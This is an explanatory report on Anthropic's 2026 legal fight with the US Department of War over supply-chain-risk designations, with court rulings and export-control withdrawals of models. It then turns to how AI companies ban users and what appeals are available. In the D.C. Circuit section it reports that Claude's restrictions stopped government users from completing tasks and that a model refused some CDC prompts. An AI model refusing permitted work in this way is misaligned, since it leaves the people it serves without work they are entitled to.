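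In the autumn of 2025 the Department asked Anthropic to replace the restrictions with a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them and kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human control, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance that AI makes possible. The Department held that the military, under elected leaders, decides which lawful operations to carry out, and that a supplier should have no veto. Hegseth told Amodei on 24 February that other vendors had never raised such concerns.

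Either side could have ended the relationship there. Nobody disputes that the Department may choose its suppliers, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch to another. But Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk" and bar it from working with the Department or any other agency. Alternatively, he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs.

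Anthropic refused on 26 February. In a social media post the next afternoon, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments that depended on it. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and the boycott in a post that ended, "This decision is final." Anthropic received formal notice on 4 March. That morning Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had written the memorandum calling the company a security threat, emailed Amodei about the draft contract, saying, "I think we are very close here."

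### Two laws with one label

The Department relied on two statutes that both use the term "supply chain risk".

Congress passed the older law, section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, in 2010 out of concern about attacks on military computer systems. It covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. The Secretary must consult procurement officials, find in writing that exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and notify Congress. The Department's regulations also require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. The law does not require the Secretary to warn the company.

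The newer one, section 4713 of title 41, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and gives the company more. An agency that wants to exclude a supplier normally has to go through these steps:

1. The agency's acquisition and information chiefs jointly recommend the exclusion.
2. The agency notifies the company and gives it as much of the basis for the recommendation as security allows. The company has 30 days to reply.
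3. The head of the agency considers the reply and decides in writing. The decision must find that national security requires the exclusion because of a supply chain risk, and that no milder measure would reasonably do. It must also specify which purchases it covers.
4. The agency tells the relevant committees of Congress.
5. The agency reviews the decision every year.

On paper, this is a better procedure than anything a company gets before BIS puts it on the Entity List. Its weakness is that the head of the agency may exclude the supplier before giving notice if he decides that "an urgent national security interest" requires immediate action. He must then give notice and a chance to reply "as soon as practicable after addressing" the urgent interest, but the statute sets no deadline in days. If removing the supplier is what addresses the interest, the reply can always come after the removal.

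Hegseth used the exception. The Department sent Anthropic a supplemental notice with its supporting materials on 19 March, Anthropic replied, and Hegseth refused on 3 June to reconsider, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog post that quotes the court's opinion at length. The exclusion was in force during the three months the company waited for an answer.

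TechNet's *Trade Associations Amicus Brief* (2026) argued that the Department had skipped the process in section 4713 and in effect debarred Anthropic without the process that debarment requires. Debarment is the ordinary way to bar a dishonest or incompetent contractor from federal work. The contractor gets notice and 30 days to respond, and the ban normally lasts no more than three years, but Anthropic's ban had no end date.

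Only the D.C. Circuit may review an exclusion under section 4713, and the excluded company has 60 days to file. Section 3252 has no such rule, so on 9 March Anthropic challenged its section 4713 designation in the D.C. Circuit and its section 3252 designation in San Francisco.

### The California ruling

In March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's order and the designation under section 3252. On 27 August she ruled against the government on nearly every claim.

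Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. The government's reasons were essentially those in a four-page memorandum by Michael, dated after both public orders, in which he complained that the company had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin thought officials' conduct showed they did not fear sabotage. Days before calling Anthropic a threat, Hegseth had considered treating it as essential to national defence, and in April officials were discussing with the company how they might use its newest model, Mythos.

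On due process, Lin first asked whether Anthropic had lost anything the Constitution protects. She applied the test from Hesai's case, which the D.C. Circuit had decided nine days earlier. The government had publicly labelled Anthropic a danger and taken away its right to compete for federal work. The government's lawyers argued that the label could not have hurt Anthropic much because its revenue had grown that spring. Lin gave this little weight because the growth came after her March order had suspended the label.

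She then considered the risk of a mistake. Michael's main fear was that Anthropic might disable Claude "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". Anthropic's technical staff explained, and no one disputed, that this is impossible. Once the Department installs a model, the model does not change and Anthropic cannot access it. A new version has to replace the old one entirely, and the Department and its cloud providers test each version before approving it. By the summer the government had stopped defending the claim. Anthropic could have corrected the claim in a letter, as WuXi could have corrected the figure for its shareholding, but Anthropic did not see the memorandum until after it sued.

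The government argued that Anthropic could ask for reconsideration afterwards. Following the D.C. Circuit's terrorism-list cases, Lin replied that a later hearing is enough only if something prevented an earlier one, and that a general appeal to "national security" does not count. She found the concern about future versions was not urgent, because the Department decides when to install them. Secrecy did not explain the lack of advance notice either, since the government had filed its whole record on the public docket.

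Section 3252 doesn't require notice. She reasoned that Congress presumably left it out because most of the expected targets were foreign adversaries with no constitutional rights. Such a law can be valid in general, but an official who uses it against an American company may still have to provide more process than it requires.

Finally, Lin struck down the boycott. The government asked her to assume that Hegseth couldn't have meant what he wrote, because he lacked the authority to order it. But nobody had withdrawn the order, and law firms had been advising military contractors to reconsider their relationship with Anthropic. An unlawful order can frighten off customers while it stands, and the Department could have enforced this one quietly by not renewing contracts.

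### The Washington ruling

On 25 September a panel of the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under section 4713 by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it.

The main dispute was over how to read Section 4713, which applies to anyone who might sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions to it, take data from it or "otherwise manipulate" it so as to deny its function. Anthropic argued that Congress meant hostile states and other bad actors. The majority read "manipulate" as to arrange or control and "deny" as to decline to grant, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article by a trade association that backed Anthropic in the case. On that reading, the company's motive doesn't matter. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and a refusal mid-operation would deny the Department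 a function it needs.

The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) relies on evidence that Claude's built-in restrictions had stopped government users from completing tasks "on more than one occasion". It also relies on evidence of a dispute over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Michael had written that an Anthropic executive questioned that use in a conversation with a contractor.

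Similar events seem less serious in Lin's account. She described a 2025 problem at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where the ordinary commercial model refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the government to fix it. Before the designation, Amodei told the Department that the company had no objection to the use in the military operation. Anthropic also told the D.C. Circuit that the episode was a misunderstanding.

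Katsas answered the argument about remote access differently from the government's lawyers in California. He accepted that Anthropic had said it had no kill switch, but reasoned that the company shapes each new version through training and that the Department can't rely on systems that "remain trapped in amber". He had raised this at the May hearing, where he said AI three months from now "will be totally different from the AI of today", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

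The majority was also lenient on whether the Department had to try less intrusive measures, such as barring Claude from weapons systems but keeping it for paperwork. In its view, Hegseth could make "a clean break" and avoid the delay and expense of examining every use by every contractor. If so, an agency with a large supply chain can easily meet the test, because a case-by-case inquiry is always slower than a ban.

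The due process claim failed because the majority thought the Department needed to move quickly and could therefore give notice and a chance to reply after the exclusion. The Department had notified Anthropic promptly, explained its reasons and given the company "a fair opportunity to contest the exclusion". Anthropic also argued that the Department had broken section 4713 by claiming an urgency that did not exist. The judges said any such error was harmless because the company had since made its case and lost.

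On the speech claim, the majority found that the Department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the Department considered essential, not because the company campaigns for AI regulation.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented, but only on the meaning of "supply chain risk". She thought the neighbouring words, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", limit "manipulate" to deliberate subversion by deceptive means. Anthropic had negotiated and enforced its restriction openly. Under the majority's reading, she warned, the next supplier must agree to the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. Her reading would have decided the case for Anthropic, so she did not need to address due process, and her silence on it does not mean she agreed with the majority.

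### What the two courts disagree about

| | California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| What the court reviewed | The orders by Trump and Hegseth, and the section 3252 designation | The section 4713 exclusion and the June refusal to reconsider it |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Did Anthropic have a right to reply first? | Yes, because the government showed no urgency | No, because the Department needed to move quickly |
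| Was the later chance to reply enough? | No | Yes |
| Did the government punish speech? | Yes | No |
| Result | The court set the measures aside | The exclusion stands |

Much of the conflict between the two rulings disappears because they address different measures. Lin considered a government-wide ban, an admittedly illegal boycott and a statute about adversaries. The D.C. Circuit considered an exclusion from one department's systems under a more broadly worded statute, and said it had "no quarrel" with her reading of the narrower one. Both rulings can therefore be in effect at the same time. Lin's removes the bans across the rest of the government and the threat to contractors' private business with Anthropic, while the Department can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of what contractors supply for them.

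The speech claims overlap more, but the two courts interpreted the events behind them differently. Lin relied heavily on the public insults and on the reference to the press in Michael's memorandum. The majority thought the refused contract term explained the exclusion by itself.

The courts also disagree about due process, and the different statutes don't explain this because the same Constitution applies under either one. Both courts accept that a government can act first and hear the company afterwards if it has a good reason, but they disagree on whether the Department had one.

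The argument for urgency is that the country was at war. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion while the case went on. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with how the Department obtains AI "during an active military conflict" (quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The Department also had a concern about Anthropic in particular, whereas in Hesai's case it offered only generalities about what listed companies might do. Congress had also written an urgency exception into section 4713.

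But Hegseth gave his officials up to 180 days to remove Claude, and Michael was still negotiating a contract the day after the formal decision. Perhaps the urgent need was to stop building Claude into more systems, with removal to follow when commanders had a replacement. That would explain the long phase-out, but not why the Department could not send its four-page memorandum on 24 February, when Hegseth threatened the designation, and read a reply by the 27th. In its *Order* (2026) of 8 April, the D.C. Circuit panel had called the meaning of "urgent" in this law a novel and difficult question.

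The harmless-error reasoning is harder to defend than the finding of urgency. In June Hegseth rejected arguments against a decision he had called final in February. His refusal is poor evidence that the same arguments would have failed before he committed himself in public. In the terrorism-list cases, and again for Hesai, the D.C. Circuit declined to guess how an agency would have responded to arguments it never invited. Here the court did not need to guess because the agency had answered, but the answer came from Hegseth, whose own decision was being challenged.

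How much an earlier hearing would have helped depends on which of the Department's reasons was the real one. If it was fear of a remote shutdown, a letter would have resolved it. If it was Anthropic's refusal to accept the clause, the two sides had already argued about that for three months, and there were no factual errors left to correct. The majority upheld the exclusion on something close to the second reason, while Lin focused on the first because most of the memorandum was about it.

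### The appeals

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed as open in mid-November. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, the company argues that the ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. Frazier (2026) argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority was wrong to rely on a dictionary when the record of Congress's debates points to a narrower purpose.

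Courts of appeals seldom grant requests for rehearing. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, nevertheless expects this one to succeed, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. A rehearing may not settle much about notice, though, because Henderson's dissent gives the other judges a way to rule for Anthropic on the statute alone.

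*Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (Metz, 2026) reported that the government had been appealing Lin's March injunction. The government regards the dispute as a matter of military command. When the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion in April, Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche called the court's order "a resounding victory for military readiness", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

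### The June withdrawal

The exclusion lost Anthropic one customer, though a very large one. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models from all users, and the company restored them on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

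Export controls restrict what foreigners may receive, but they can also take a product away from Americans. A developer serves all its users through the same website and programming interface. If it can't reliably tell which of them are foreign, closing the model to everyone may be the only safe way to comply.

The law gives a developer very little protection, because BIS can act by private letter without a hearing, and the courts' usual review of an agency's evidence does not apply to export controls. Unlike most companies that BIS restricts, Anthropic is American and can undoubtedly claim due process. But a court might well decide that a model that could help someone break into computer networks was too urgent a threat to allow a few days' notice.

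A short withdrawal of models can also harm a company and end before any existing procedure has finished, which gives the company a strong incentive to negotiate instead. The models were gone for 19 days. The D.C. Circuit took 28 days to rule on Anthropic's emergency motion in the spring, so on that schedule the models would have returned before the court ruled. Lin acted faster, within about three weeks of the lawsuit. A supplier has 20 days just to reply when BIS intends to refuse its export licence.

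Customers are in an even weaker position. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), the government was about to stop paying a nursing home, and its elderly residents faced having to move. The Supreme Court ruled that the residents had no constitutional right to a hearing because the government had acted against the home, and their loss, however serious, was only an indirect result. A company that had built its product on one of the withdrawn models would probably have no right to a hearing either. It could seek a remedy under its contract with Anthropic, but AI companies, like cloud providers, usually reserve the right to suspend a service when the law requires it.

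### A voluntary framework

The same month, President Trump signed an executive order that called for a "voluntary framework" under which the government would get access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's article argues that the result is a licensing system in practice. Commerce had just shown that it could take a model off the market, and OpenAI initially limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request.

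The government has a substantive case. A developer that declines to take part breaks no law, and early access lets officials learn what a model can do and warn hospitals and power companies before criminals get it. Developers have also shared models this way on their own initiative. Anthropic briefed senior officials on Mythos before it let anyone outside the company use the model, and it gave national security agencies free help securing critical software. This happened in the spring, while Anthropic and the government were in court against each other.

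Still, a request means something different when it comes from an agency that has recently used its power to compel. The Supreme Court dealt with a similar arrangement in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered objectionable for young readers, thanked them in advance for their cooperation, and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. Distributors stopped selling the books. The state argued that it had only given advice. The Court found a system of informal censorship and objected in part that publishers got no notice or hearing before their books were listed.

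That case was about books, and courts have not settled how far the First Amendment protects the release of an AI model. Either way, a developer that agrees to a government request to delay a release has no order to appeal and no written reasons to dispute. If it is the only developer to receive such a request, it can't easily show that its competitors got better treatment. A formal licence would in some ways protect it more, because an applicant for an export licence is entitled to the reasons for an intended refusal.

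A formal system has drawbacks too. It would need staff, published criteria and a legal deadline, and developers would have to apply for every release, even those that worry nobody, so they have good reason to prefer a phone call. Outsiders are less able to judge the arrangement, because the administration was refusing in early November to release information about the framework, as The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

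### How Europe would do it

The EU's AI Act of 2024 gives the European Commission explicit power to do what Commerce did in June. Under Article 93, the Commission may ask the provider of a general-purpose model, such as those behind Claude or ChatGPT, to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that ignores the request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

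The Act takes the provider's hearing rights from the EU's general rules on unsafe products. The authority must state the exact grounds for a measure and tell the provider what remedies it has. Before acting, it must give the provider at least ten working days to respond. If the matter is too urgent, the authority may act first, but it must hear the provider as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. Before taking a measure, the Commission may also open a "structured dialogue" in which the provider can offer binding commitments. Before imposing a fine, it must send the provider its preliminary findings and let it reply. The provider can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's courts.

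| | Section 4713 | US export controls, by letter | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to reply before the measure | 30 days | None | At least 10 working days |
| If the matter is urgent | Reply afterwards, "as soon as practicable" | No separate rule | Reply afterwards, with a prompt review |
| Must the authority give reasons? | Yes, as far as security allows | Not publicly | Yes, the exact grounds |
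| Review of the evidence in court | Yes, in the D.C. Circuit | Mostly excluded | Yes, in the EU's courts |

The European procedure also has an urgency exception, so a Commission official convinced that a model was dangerous could order its withdrawal overnight. In Europe, though, the provider would then have a right to a prompt review, and a court could later examine whether the matter had been urgent. The Act would not cover a dispute like Anthropic's first one. It does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and a European defence ministry that wanted to drop a supplier over a contract term would act under procurement law and its own national rules.

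## What does an AI company owe the users it bans?

Anthropic banned 11.4 million user accounts in the first half of 2026, while it was arguing in court that the government had excluded it without a fair hearing. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), users filed 398,000 appeals in those six months, and the company overturned 42,000 bans. Constitutional due process doesn't bind Anthropic, so banned users have to rely on a contract, an appeal form and, in Europe, newer rights that may not cover chatbots.

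### How a ban happens

Enforcement usually starts with software. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes monitoring conversations with classifiers, which are versions of Claude that each look for a particular kind of violation. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* describes a mix of automated tools and human oversight. Neither document gives the share of bans that a person reviews before they take effect.

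After a flag, the company may warn the user, suspend the account or close it. Anthropic bases warnings to businesses that use Claude through its programming interface (API) on violations across the whole account, so a business can get a warning for what its customers type. Companies can also act for reasons unrelated to the conversation. Anthropic bans people who sign up from a country it doesn't serve or who are under 18, and OpenAI lists account sharing and failure to complete an identity check as grounds.

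Identity checks also control access to the strongest models. In April 2025 OpenAI began asking organisations to verify themselves with a government ID before using some of its most advanced models through the API. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* tells users to expect a check when they open "certain capabilities" or during routine reviews. An outside firm, Persona, collects a photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. Business Today (2026) reported that in April 2026 a spokesperson described these checks as limited to a small number of suspected abuse cases.

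People who fail an age check can try again and then fill in a form, but that may not help if the check can't recognise them. Seamus (2026) wrote in *Help with age verification*, a post on a website for blind and low-vision users of Apple devices, that Anthropic had paused his account because it thought he was a child. He said the age check failed every time, and that the link and his chance to appeal would expire after 28 days.

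To appeal an ordinary ban, an Anthropic user logs in to the closed account and fills in a form for the company's Safeguards team. OpenAI puts an appeal link in its email to the banned user. Neither company promises on its help page to answer by a certain date or to explain a refusal. Banned Anthropic users can usually export their data, though the company may restrict the export depending on the violation.

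Complaints on the companies' forums suggest what a ban is like for users. Sungat wrote in *API Organization Deactivated Without Prior Warning* that OpenAI never cited a specific violation and that the account still held prepaid credits. *Account Deactivated* is a complaint about appeals refused without explanation, and a reply to it confirmed that a "known issue" had wrongly closed some OpenAI accounts. In *Appeal for lifting AG ToS ban* (2026), a user of Google's coding tool Antigravity guessed at the offence, said they had disconnected third-party software and promised to comply in future. These posts give only one side, and people whose appeals succeed quickly have little reason to post.

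### Bans, appeals and reversals

Anthropic (2025) counted 1.1 million bans in the second half of 2024. It then reported 690,000 in early 2025 and 1.45 million later that year. The next total was almost eight times the 1.45 million figure.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Bans overturned | Success rate of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | About 1,000 | 2.9% |
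| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Appeals have stayed at 3% to 5% of the number of bans, but their success rate tripled in 2026. Anthropic does not explain the increase on its page. Its systems may have made more mistakes, its reviewers may have become more lenient, or it may have begun to ban people on grounds that are easier to disprove, such as age.

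The 42,000 reversals, about 230 a day, are roughly a minimum for the number of mistaken bans. The bans that people appealed almost certainly aren't typical of the rest; if they were, the true number would be 1.2 million. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that three Chinese AI developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities, and few of those account holders would have appealed. But the reversals also leave out innocent users who give up and switch to a competitor.

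OpenAI's bans are harder to assess because its *Trust & transparency* page gives totals for government data requests and child-safety reports but no headline figure for bans or appeals.

### Bans based on ownership

On 4 September 2025 Anthropic extended its regional limits from customers' location to their ownership, barring any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in a region it doesn't serve, such as China (*Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*, 2025). The company argued that Chinese law can force firms to share data or help intelligence services, whatever their staff prefer, and that such firms could use Claude's answers to train competing models. It expected to lose revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). The expected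 loss makes the security motive more believable, although the rule also keeps out competitors.

ChatGPT was already unavailable in China before Anthropic's restriction, as Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) reported, and in July 2024 OpenAI had begun blocking API traffic from countries it doesn't support. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) nonetheless called Anthropic's restriction the first time a US AI company had limited sales to China. Anthropic's ownership test was new, because OpenAI's published limits have mainly depended on the user's location.

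Anthropic announced its rule 25 days before the Commerce Department issued the Affiliates Rule, which Commerce has since suspended. Anthropic's rule is still in place, and it covers companies that the Affiliates Rule would not. The Toronto laboratory in the earlier example, wholly owned by an unlisted Chinese games company, could buy chips under the Affiliates Rule but could not use Claude.

The announcement describes no procedure for disputing a finding about ownership. If Anthropic misidentified the owner, the laboratory could send a share register through the ordinary appeal form. If the finding was correct, the laboratory would have nothing to rebut, because Anthropic argues that a subsidiary's good intentions don't protect it from its parent's government.

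### Why the Constitution doesn't cover a company's ban

In 1971 a privately owned Pennsylvania utility cut off Catherine Jackson's electricity over unpaid bills without the notice and hearing she said she was owed. She argued that the utility was acting for the state because the state regulated it heavily and had its disconnection terms on file. In *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison* (1974) the Supreme Court ruled against her because the state had not ordered the disconnection. The utility's local monopoly did not change the result. AI companies have competitors and are much less regulated, so a banned user's claim would probably be weaker than Jackson's.

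The exception is a decision that belongs to the government. Under *Blum v. Yaretsky* (1982), a state is responsible for a private choice only if it coerced that choice or encouraged it so strongly that it counts as the state's own. A ban that an official ordered could meet this test. Customer checks required by law come closer to meeting it than ordinary bans do, though the provider often still chooses whom to refuse. Anthropic's ownership rule almost certainly doesn't qualify, because the company adopted it on its own initiative.

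Officials can also apply pressure without giving an order. After the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, urged banks and insurers to reconsider their ties to the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group. According to the NRA, she also told the insurance market Lloyd's that she would go easy on unrelated violations if it stopped insuring gun groups. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) a unanimous Supreme Court held that this, if true, violated the First Amendment. Officials may criticise a group and try to persuade others to drop it, but they may not threaten government action in order to punish or suppress its speech. To tell persuasion from a threat, courts consider:

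- the official's words and tone;
- whether the official had regulatory power over the company;
- whether the company understood the message as a threat;
- whether the message referred to consequences for refusing.

A banned AI user could use this test against an official who had pressured the provider, much as the booksellers' suppliers in *Bantam Books* challenged the Rhode Island commission. But the claim would be against the official, so winning would not necessarily reopen the account. The user may not get damages either. In July 2025 an appeals court held that Vullo was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough in 2018.

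The user would also have to prove that government pressure caused the ban. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the plaintiffs said the Biden administration had pressed social networks to remove their posts. They lost because they could not trace the removals to officials rather than to the networks' own policies. An AI company with a broad usage policy can usually cite its own reason for a ban.

*Vullo* also protects speech, so it would be useful to a newspaper that lost its account after criticising a minister, but would do little for a Malaysian chip designer that lost its account after a phone call from the Commerce Department.

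### What the contract promises

Most users therefore have only the terms that the company wrote. Outside Europe, Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) let it suspend anyone's access "at any time without notice" and cap its liability at six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater. The European version allows a ban without notice only if Anthropic believes the user has materially broken the terms, or for legal or security reasons. Otherwise, a subscriber gets 30 days' notice and a refund for the unused period.

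Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* normally require it to give business customers 30 days' notice before ending a contract. If it alleges a breach, it must describe the breach and let the customer fix it within that time. But it can suspend a customer immediately if it reasonably believes that the customer, or any of the customer's own users, has broken the usage policy.

The contract requires the company only to make "reasonable efforts" to give written notice of a suspension, sets no maximum length for one, and excludes liability for the resulting losses. A suspension can therefore do most of the harm of a termination without the 30-day wait. Disputes go to a private arbitrator in San Francisco or Dublin after 45 days of informal talks, though either side can ask a court for an injunction.

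### What European law adds

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024, does bind private companies. Three of its articles deal with people who lose content or accounts:

- **Article 17** covers hosting services, which store information for their users. They must explain a restriction by giving the facts, the law or contract term, any use of automated tools, and the ways to appeal.
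- **Article 20** covers online platforms, which also make users' information public. They must accept complaints free of charge for at least six months, and may not decide them by automated means alone.
- **Article 21** lets a platform's users take a dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. It costs them little or nothing, but the decision does not bind the platform.

Lawmakers adopted these definitions in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. A chatbot that saves past conversations arguably stores information for its users, so Article 17 may apply. It doesn't publish those conversations, so Articles 20 and 21 probably don't apply, except to features such as OpenAI's public catalogue of custom chatbots.

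OpenAI's report for 2025 covers ChatGPT, its search function, the catalogue, a developer forum and the video tool Sora, while Anthropic reports only on the parts of Claude.ai that it considers within the Act.

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission named ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). From January 2027 OpenAI will have to assess and reduce the risks its service poses, including those to fundamental rights, elections and minors. The decision doesn't give banned users a right to complain, because Articles 20 and 21 of the Digital Services Act apply to online platforms, not search engines.

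The DSA may not cover ordinary chats. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* reports 185.6 million monthly users of ChatGPT search in the EU, but Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that most people use ChatGPT without necessarily searching the web. They think the chat function might still count as a "related system" that OpenAI must include in its risk assessment.

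Even where Article 17 applies, it covers only restrictions based on information the user provided. That would include a ban for requesting malware, but probably not a ban for having a Chinese parent company or failing a face check.

Individuals may have another argument under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which limits decisions that significantly affect a person and are made without meaningful human involvement. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeals court applied this rule to drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for suspected fraud, and found that the human involvement was little more than symbolic. Those drivers had lost their livelihoods, and a freelance programmer banned from a chatbot might be able to show a comparable effect, but someone who used it for recipes would struggle to.

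The EU's 2019 platform-to-business regulation protects only some of the businesses an AI company might ban. A covered service must give reasons when it suspends a business customer and 30 days' notice before it ends the service altogether, with exceptions for legal duties and repeated breaches. But the regulation covers intermediaries that connect businesses with consumers, such as app stores and marketplaces. A developer that sells an app inside ChatGPT might qualify, while a firm that buys access to a model for its own product would not. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed repealing the regulation and keeping parts of it for a transition period.

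### How often European complaints succeed

European users have won a large share of their complaints against social networks and online shops. Platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally in the first two years of the Digital Services Act, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). In *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, Maynard calculated a reversal rate of 39.1% for the second half of 2025 from the largest platforms' own reports. YouTube reversed its decision in 9.6% of the complaints it decided, TikTok in 46.2% and the clothing retailer SHEIN in 93.5%.

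Anthropic's 10.6% is close to YouTube's rate, but the comparison is weak evidence about accuracy. A low rate can come from careful first decisions or careless reviews, and most complaints to SHEIN presumably concern product listings rather than bans. The reviews may also be poor. KPMG found that in audits under the Act, content moderation duties drew the most negative opinions, and complaint handling was among the worst.

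Maynard counted 7,770 disputes decided by outside bodies in the same half-year, of which 85.5% went against the platform. That share probably overstates how often the platforms were wrong. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers about 10,200 decisions that the centre, one of these bodies, made between April 2025 and March 2026. In 72% of them, the platform never supplied the disputed content and the user won by default. Where the centre could review the content, it overturned 59% of the platforms' decisions.

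Account closures, the closest match to an AI ban, did worse. The centre received more than 5,000 eligible requests about suspended accounts but could review fewer than 150. It overturned 35% of the suspensions it reviewed. Winning may not restore the account. Eder, Russo and colleagues report in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that the outcome matched the recommendation of another body, User Rights, in nearly 90% of TikTok cases but only about 13% of cases involving Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Two of them work for User Rights, which has an interest in making platforms comply.

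Disputes about a chatbot would raise a similar problem, because the evidence would be a private conversation that the company holds. The user could supply a copy, unless Anthropic had restricted data export for that user because of the alleged violation.

### Are the companies' reasons good enough?

Companies worry that explanations teach abusers how to avoid detection, which is a fair concern about some details. A fraud ring with fifty accounts could send a slightly different request from each and use precise explanations to work out which requests a classifier flags. But a company can give the rule, the date and the type of request without revealing how it detected the problem. "Someone used this account to write phishing emails on 3 April" would let an innocent firm check whether the culprit was an employee or someone with a stolen password.

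European law already allows for the concern that explaining a ban could reveal too much. Article 17 of the Digital Services Act requires reasons to be only as specific as is reasonably possible, and it exempts bulk deceptive advertising. The concern is also much weaker for bans based on age or ownership, because stating those grounds reveals little.

Volume is a stronger argument, at least against human review before every ban. Spending ten minutes on each of Anthropic's 11.4 million bans would take about 2,100 reviewers half a year. Reviewing the 398,000 appeals at the same pace would take about 75. Better explanations might double the number of appeals, but Anthropic could still afford 150 reviewers. Telling users which rule a classifier matched takes almost no extra work, because the classifier has already sorted the violation into a category.

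Companies also need to act quickly when the abuse is real. In November 2025 Anthropic described a hacking campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. It had banned the accounts involved as it found them over ten days, and giving their users thirty days' notice would have been unreasonable.

The remaining argument is that a banned user can go elsewhere. This is mostly true for someone who pays $20 a month for a chatbot. They may lose some money, and they lose their saved conversations if they can't export them, but they can open an account with a competitor the same day. A short explanation and a working appeal would protect most of their interests.

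A business built on one model has more to lose. Suppose a firm in Lyon sells contract-drafting software that runs entirely on Claude to 400 law offices. One lawyer pastes in something that a classifier flags, and Anthropic suspends the firm's API account. All 400 offices lose the software at once. If the firm earns €5,000 a day and needs three weeks to adapt its prompts and tests to another model, it loses €105,000, none of which it could recover under the commercial terms. The firm could have prepared a backup, as many do, but a small company may not be able to afford maintaining its product on two models.

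Providers can also use measures milder than a ban with business customers. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, it told developers that if its systems kept flagging their traffic for biological risks, it would usually warn them about a week before cutting them off. If a developer sent an anonymous identifier for each user, OpenAI could block one end user instead of the whole company. A provider can keep the account open during the warning period and use a classifier to block dangerous answers.

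Companies sometimes cut off a business without accusing it of anything. In June 2025 the coding-tool maker Windsurf, which OpenAI was reportedly about to buy, complained that Anthropic had given it less than five days' notice before ending most of its direct access to Claude. In 2026 OpenAI gave Cursor about three months' notice. A company may decline to supply a competitor, but neither case involved an abuser who could exploit a warning, so that risk can't explain why Windsurf got less notice.

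## What safeguards should apply before anyone is cut off?

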